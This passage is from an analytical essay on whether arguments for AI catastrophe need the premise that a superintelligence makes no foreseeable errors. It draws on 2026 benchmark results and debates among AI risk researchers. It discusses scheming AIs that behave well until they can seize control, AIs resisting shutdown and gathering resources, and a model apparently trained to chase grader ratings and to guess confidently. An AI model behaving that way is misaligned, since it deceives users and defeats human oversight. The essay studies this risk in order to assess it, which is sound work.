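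Like the invented models, real models can be more capable overall and still have uneven abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The more capable systems were stronger across the whole profile but had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses as the others. Language and knowledge of facts were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, were among the weakest.

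Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so any progress improves everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities improve together because developers work on all of them. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

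The post finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation. After general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to all other abilities. But this pattern was only borderline significant.

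The premise is more likely to hold in a deep world. In a contingent one, people keep their advantage at a skill until a developer pays to remove it, and developers might never bother with a skill that no customer wants. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) makes this idea mathematical by treating training as a limited budget. It proves that gains in ability stay uneven if training keeps concentrating on some skills, unless the skills share enough structure.

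But uneven gains can take every skill past the human level. Suppose that mathematics gets 90% of a training budget and reading facial expressions gets 1%. If developers increase the whole budget a hundredfold and keep the same shares, reading facial expressions will get more training than mathematics did before. Both skills could become superhuman while the gap between them remained.

It is hard to measure whether such gaps are closing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test when someone else scores 4 doesn't make you 50% better at mathematics. So a gap may shrink on one scale and grow on another. Tests of efficiency partly avoid this problem because they measure whether people can improve on the AI's answers, not how much their abilities differ.

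### The evidence from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The leading AI models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, but the gap closed within months.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November results for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted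 one.

The difference between the setups shows that some apparent gaps in intelligence are partly gaps in memory. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, yet did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised the model's scores by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

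*A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls it a "capability contortion" when an AI uses its strengths to work around a weakness, such as a lack of long-term memory. The paper warns that these workarounds can create a brittle illusion of general ability, which is a good reason to test a system on longer and less familiar tasks. But a workaround may fully make up for a weakness, as good notes can for a detective's poor memory. If people still can't find an error to correct on those tasks, it doesn't matter for efficiency that the system relied on a workaround.

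A claim of efficiency should therefore name the setup as well as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra has no visible gap on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and a large one without it. Even the perfect score doesn't establish efficiency at these games, because the best human players might find shorter solutions.

The same model has an easily predictable bias. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it factual questions and let it decline to answer. Of the questions it could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining. If it can correctly answer half of a set of 100 questions, it will give about 50 right answers and 29.5 wrong ones, so 37% of its answers will be wrong. Anyone who knows this can improve on the model by treating its answers as less reliable than they are presented to be.

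But ability doesn't seem to make guessing unavoidable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. In the same example, under 4% of its answers would be wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have a good idea of when it is guessing but not tell its users. In that case its statements are biased, though its beliefs might not be.

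Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants. People still seem far better at this, which matters because an AI would need to understand people to deceive them. But Mowshowitz also says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Training may have taught it to seek high ratings instead of helping the user. If so, it could understand users well and still disappoint them, without making any mistake in pursuing its own goals.

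In August 2026 the cognitive scientist Marcus argued in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that people who expect AI to succeed everywhere because it has succeeded in mathematics commit a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Marcus argued that mathematics is a special case because computers can check proofs and generate endless practice problems with guaranteed answers; nobody can check a military strategy in this way.

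Some of Marcus's doubts were about mathematics itself, and these look much weaker since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The point about checking is still a good one. It suggests that AI will improve fastest in domains with quick, reliable feedback, including some that matter for risk. A hacker soon finds out whether a break-in has worked, and a trader whether a trade has made money.

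An AI could not practise a secret campaign against all of humanity, so it might be worse at this than at other tasks. But efficiency is measured relative to people, and people have never practised fighting a superintelligence either. Critics have a stronger case for a lasting human advantage in areas where people have plenty of experience and AI gets little reliable feedback, perhaps in judging whom to trust over many years.

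### Could a superintelligence correct itself?

The Arbital commenter argued that a superintelligence would not knowingly keep a bias and so must be efficient, which would rule out any such advantage. That argument fails if the AI misses even a few errors that humans catch. Suppose an AI's first draft of its predictions contains 1,000 errors, of which the AI finds 95% and humans find 60%. The AI is much better at this task, but it misses 50 errors. If humans are as good at finding those 50 as the rest, they will find 30 of them, so the AI isn't efficient.

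Rechecking will help only if the AI can catch errors it missed the first time. If it found 95% of the remaining errors on each pass, two more passes would leave almost none. But an AI with a blind spot keeps missing the same error, as the Go program did when it rated its chance of winning as high until it was trapped.

Predicting one's own errors is a task like any other, so an AI with uneven abilities may be bad at it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, among the weaknesses of current models. It contrasts these models with a procrastinating student who gets a D on a midterm and then works harder. Defining "superintelligence" to include perfect prediction of its own errors wouldn't show that anyone will build such a system.

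The commenter's assumption that an AI won't knowingly keep a bias also needs qualifying, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. People who know about an optical illusion still see two equal lines as unequal and need a ruler to correct their judgement. An AI may likewise know that its quick judgements are biased but have no time to check them.

There is a better version of the argument. Suppose that people have found a rule for predicting the AI's error *a* − *x* from their knowledge *K*. If the AI learns the rule, it can subtract the predicted error and announce

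$$a' = a - E[\,a - x \mid K\,]$$

This new estimate has no error that people could predict from *K*. Making the correction is easy, so the argument depends on whether the AI can find every rule that people can. In weather forecasting it probably could, since it could search millions of its own past forecasts and read everything people had published about its mistakes. It would have much less to learn from in a domain where outcomes are rare or take decades to arrive. The improved argument therefore supports efficiency in domains with plenty of feedback, where Marcus would expect AI to do well anyway.

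### When "not yet superintelligent" is a fair reply

When someone points out a silly mistake by GPT-6.2 Astra, a defender of the premise can answer that the model isn't a superintelligence. In 2026 this is a fair reply, because there is evidence for it besides the mistake. The model performs well below human level on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3.

The reply could become a way to avoid refutation if AI develops as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. By definition, a savant system with serious weaknesses in the domains of interest is not a superintelligence, so if every future AI is such a system, a defender will always be able to say "not yet." But a defender who uses this reply can't then apply the premise to savant systems. For example, someone who excuses an AI's blunders because it isn't superintelligent can't also assume that it will foresee every plan to stop it.

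*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting any finding that AI can't do something whenever a new model appears. Critics should accept this, since GPT-6 Astra nearly completed a benchmark on which its predecessors had scored under 1% six months earlier. But retesting only the old weaknesses favours defenders of the premise, because a new model may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

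Testers should therefore also record how hard it is to find a new task that people can do and the latest model can't. ARC Prize already looks for such tasks and has produced three generations of its benchmark. People outperformed AI on each one at launch, but that is weak evidence that unevenness will last, because the designers were searching for tasks with such a gap. How much effort the search took would be better evidence. If AI's average advantage over people is growing faster than the variation in that advantage across tasks, each search should take longer than the one before.

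A defender could turn this into a prediction, for instance that finding a gap in the best models of 2028 will take ten times as much work as finding one in the best models of 2026. If testers still found one in an afternoon, the reply "not yet" would be much weaker.

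## Whether arguments for AI risk need the premise

If AI systems always keep some weaknesses that people can foresee, the efficiency premise is false, but AI could still be dangerous. A commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. The commenter took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way" than people, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. In the commenter's view, an AI that also became better at everything else would make it harder for people to do anything useful, but this would not change the nature of the safety problem or of the AI's economic value.

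Another commenter defended efficiency as an important basic idea, but conceded that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". The two commenters were probably Christiano and Yudkowsky, who argued about related questions elsewhere in Arbital's comments in December 2015.

The first commenter even thought that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. Suppose a hospital lets an AI choose drug doses. If the AI makes no error that the doctors could foresee, they only have to worry about whether its goals match theirs. If it excels at diagnosing rare diseases but sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, they also have to worry about its competence. The commenter was willing to assume that an AI was efficient relative to an average college graduate, at least as a first step in safety research.

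### Goals and resources

The usual argument for AI risk makes five claims:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Those goals will differ from what people want.
3. Gathering resources and staying switched on will help with almost any goal.
4. The AI systems will be able to defeat people who oppose them.
5. People won't get a second try.

An AI can pursue the wrong goal even if it isn't good at pursuing it. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The wish would have been bad whoever granted it, because it meant he couldn't eat.

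*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that slightly wrong goals in an AI are a serious danger, but a less worrying one than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. Its main reason is that nobody needs to build an AI with long-term goals that would be safe even if the AI pursued them to an extreme. For example, an AI that answers tax questions might have odd motives that never cause anything worse than strange answers.

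The claim about resources also depends on how an AI pursues its goals. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, maximising a utility function seems to lead quickly to an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions. Anything outside the agent's control might affect the result, so the agent has a reason to control it. But an AI that books a flight and then stops has little reason to take over the airline. A critic can therefore dispute the claim by arguing that real AI systems will be more like the booking program than the maximiser. This dispute doesn't depend on how efficient the AI is, because an agent can want resources whether or not it is good at getting them.

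### How much better an AI would have to be

An AI system would need ability to defeat its opponents, but it wouldn't have to be free of foreseeable errors. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. One danger is a "Schemer", who pretends to do everything as the child would but plans to change course after getting the job. An ordinary dishonest adult could do this and end up with the company despite making many mistakes, including some that the child could spot.

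The adult only needs to be better than the child at a few things, such as deception and business. Similarly, an AI that was much better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning might not need to be better at anything else. Which abilities would be decisive depends on what the AI controls at the start and on how people defend themselves.

A simple model gives some idea of how the odds might change with ability. Christiano (2015) described it in *I am pretty surprised by ho...* (title truncated by Arbital), a comment in a debate about whether a highly capable AI could have any goal at all. Two projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Luck affects each project's productivity, typically by a factor of about two. Christiano estimated that a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time.

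The same model can describe a contest between an AI and people. If the AI is typically *k* times as productive as its opponents, its chance of winning is

$$P(\text{AI wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| AI's typical productivity relative to its opponents | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.95 times | 48% |
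| Equal | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 66% |
| 2 times | 76% |
| 5 times | 95% |
| 10 times | 99% |

The chance rises smoothly, with no jump at the point where people can no longer foresee the AI's errors. The model is very crude, because it reduces a conflict to one number and leaves out that people start out in control of the factories, armies and electricity supply. An AI that is ten times as productive as its opponents at every task it attempts might still lose if they turn off the power.

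Instrumental efficiency compares an agent with the best plan that any human can think of, but the governments and companies opposing an AI may not use that plan. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well governments would respond. Yudkowsky pointed to the start of the Covid pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration stopped hospitals from using their own tests while the official ones were giving wrong results. Ngo replied that many countries also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't predicted. The lockdowns make the pandemic poor evidence that governments would do nothing about a dangerous AI. It is still good evidence that governments often adopt sensible measures long after someone first thinks of them.

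An AI with a serious flaw could also win if nobody found the flaw in time. Users of the Go program KataGo missed its weakness for years, until researchers trained another program to search for it over a very large number of games. If each human plan had a 1% chance of finding an AI's fatal weakness, people would have a 63% chance of finding it in 100 independent attempts. So whether an AI's flaws would save anyone depends heavily on how many attempts people get.

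Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected an AI takeover to come mainly from superintelligence, but he described superintelligence as "way up in the stratosphere", far above the minimum ability needed. He didn't say what that minimum was, and acknowledged that it is hard to know which tasks an AI of a given ability will manage. Even for Go, whose rules are completely known, he had not predicted in 2014 that a program would beat the best players two years later. His remark supports the view that an AI could be dangerous without being efficient, but it doesn't specify a level of ability at which anyone could test that view.

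Yudkowsky also described a Law of Earlier Failure, which says that people like to imagine failing at the most interesting part of a problem but usually fail earlier, at a duller one. A company that worries about serving a million users may collapse because it can't hire enough programmers. Yudkowsky was explaining a mistake in his own forecasts, but the law applies equally well to people who picture humanity losing to a flawless planner, because an AI with obvious faults might defeat humanity first. In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to do for 167 years, whether or not its human partner could have improved on some of its choices.

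### Disasters without a contest

An AI might not need to fight anyone. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, Christiano described a future in which people delegate a lot of mental work to AI systems that aren't doing what they want. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why people couldn't take the work back. Christiano answered that they might have nothing comparably efficient to give it to, so opting out could require very difficult coordination, and that they might also be unsure how things were going.

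Suppose most banks let AI systems decide whom to lend to, and the systems gradually start favouring borrowers who will make the banks' reports look good. A bank that went back to human loan officers would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Each bank might prefer that they all switch back but be unwilling to go first. The systems could make plenty of errors that a good loan officer would recognise and still be used, as long as they were cheaper overall. Christiano's argument is therefore compatible with the uneven abilities of existing AI. But it is harder to argue that this scenario would lead to extinction than that a hostile superintelligence would, since banks, regulators and voters would have years to notice that something was wrong.

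People could also misuse an AI that has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse and accidents as a separate route to catastrophe, and cite an AI system that researchers designed to find medicines. The system was easy to repurpose, and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Producing and spreading such a chemical would still require people and equipment. The danger comes from what the AI adds to human abilities, so it doesn't depend on whether experts could predict some of the system's mistakes.

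### Can people learn on the way up?

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI may become very powerful but deny that people will get only one try at making it safe. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by building successive versions and fixing the problems that appeared. Barnett and colleagues expect the same for AI because power comes in degrees. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will be able to observe problems and correct them.

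They make the same argument about genetically enhanced humans. After many generations of enhancement, such people might easily defeat everyone else. But there would be many intermediate generations, and if the early ones were cruel or unstable, geneticists could change their approach. Barnett and colleagues add that AI companies already work this way. Language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without finding a complete solution to alignment.

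Microsoft is an example of power without efficiency. In 2000 an American judge ordered Microsoft to split in two for breaking competition law, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the company stayed whole. It resisted the government with lawyers, and made blunders in court that outsiders could see at the time. It also accepted restrictions on how it did business, so people had some success in correcting its behaviour.

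But an AI might be much harder to correct than a company. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that corporations consist of humans, so other humans can generally understand what they might do. Microsoft's employees can refuse orders or give evidence against the company. No company can quickly make itself far more intelligent, but Yudkowsky told Ngo that a sufficiently capable AI would do so if people lost control of it. If he is right, an AI might be in the middle range while its developers are testing it and leave that range soon after it escapes.

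Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that doesn't depend on such a leap. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they contrast the time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas and survive their mistakes, with the time after, when the AI must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Methods that engineers could test only in the earlier period must therefore work the first time in the later one.

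Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp distinction unless AI goes instantly from weak to all-powerful. But even if AI improves very gradually, there must be a first time at which a revolt would succeed, so gradual progress doesn't remove the untested step. It does let engineers test systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, which should be far more informative than testing much weaker ones.

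How informative those tests are depends on whether an AI would behave the same way once it could win. Cold Takes considers letting several adults run the child's company for a trial period, during which they couldn't take it over. A schemer who understood this would behave as well as an honest adult until the trial ended, so good behaviour during the trial would not be evidence of honesty.

This reply is strongest if the AI is efficient. An efficient AI wouldn't start a revolt that people could see was going to fail, but an AI that makes foreseeable mistakes might act too soon. Suppose that 100 different AI systems all want to seize power, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly thinking that it can. The chance that at least one gives itself away is

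$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The figure would be much lower if the 100 systems were copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same judgement. People would also have to recognise the failed revolt as a revolt and fix its cause, instead of just training the AI not to get caught. An AI could also be patient without being efficient, just as most prisoners know not to climb the fence while a guard is watching. But someone who says there will be no warning at all is assuming the AI will make almost no mistakes about when to act, which is close to assuming efficiency in that domain.

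Yudkowsky and Soares have also compared AIs to dragons. They argue that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter much how slowly they grew, because the adults would eventually agree to kill you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter. That is a fair objection to using the story as evidence, but the story does show that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons are small. Barnett and colleagues have evidence against this assumption for language models, though all of it comes from models that couldn't have taken over.

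The two sides therefore disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. When Soares joined the 2021 discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he suggested that much of Ngo's hope depended on a period of "half-capable" AI, in which people could learn practical methods of alignment and perhaps use the AI to make the world safer. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a period, but he didn't rule it out. If there is one, people can check whether methods that worked on one generation of AI also work on the next. Repeated successes would be evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view, though they couldn't prove that the methods would work on a generation not yet tested.

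### Serious risk and near-certain doom

Swoboda and colleagues end their reconstruction of the usual argument with a much stronger claim, that it would be "virtually impossible" for people to regain control from a hostile superintelligence. The argument uses something like the full efficiency premise here, because if people could reliably foresee some of the AI's errors in hacking or strategy, they might base a plan on them. An AI with overwhelming force could win despite such errors, but then its force would explain the victory, and a defender of the argument would have to explain how the AI got that force. Efficiency isn't sufficient either, because the AI would also need a workable answer to every countermeasure.

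The weaker claims are easier to test:

| Claim | Ability it requires | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will pursue goals | Enough to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way | Very capable systems reliably stop at obstacles |
| Their goals will differ from ours | No particular level | Trained systems keep the intended goals in unfamiliar situations |
| They will seek resources and avoid being switched off | Enough to see that these would help | Capable systems pass up easy and apparently unobserved chances to gain power |
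| They can defeat human opposition | Superiority in a few decisive domains | Defenders keep beating the strongest AI attackers in realistic exercises |
| There will be no second try | Enough to stay in control after winning | People regain control after an AI has seriously escaped it |
| Every countermeasure will fail | Roughly, efficiency in the decisive domains, plus an answer to each countermeasure | A countermeasure works even though the AI knows all about it |

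Researchers can look for most of this evidence in AI systems that are far from superintelligent. For example, they can give an AI an easy opportunity to copy itself to another computer and see whether it does. A scheming AI might decline and wait for a better opportunity, so a single refusal would be weak evidence against scheming. But the prediction concerns systems that exist, and researchers can repeat the test with different opportunities and on each new generation of systems.

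Without the premise, the argument supports a less certain conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the five claims in the usual argument is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A one-in-three chance of extinction would still be an extraordinary danger, even with that much doubt about every claim. To be 95% sure of extinction, they would have to be about 99% sure of each claim on average, and would need very strong grounds for each, including the claim that people would lose.

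The calculation covers only one way a disaster could happen, and companies will build many AI systems. Suppose that each of ten successive generations has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, given that no earlier generation has caused one. The total risk is about 40%. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total is just under 10%. Neither total requires the assumption that any of the systems is efficient, and they differ only in how much people learn from each generation.
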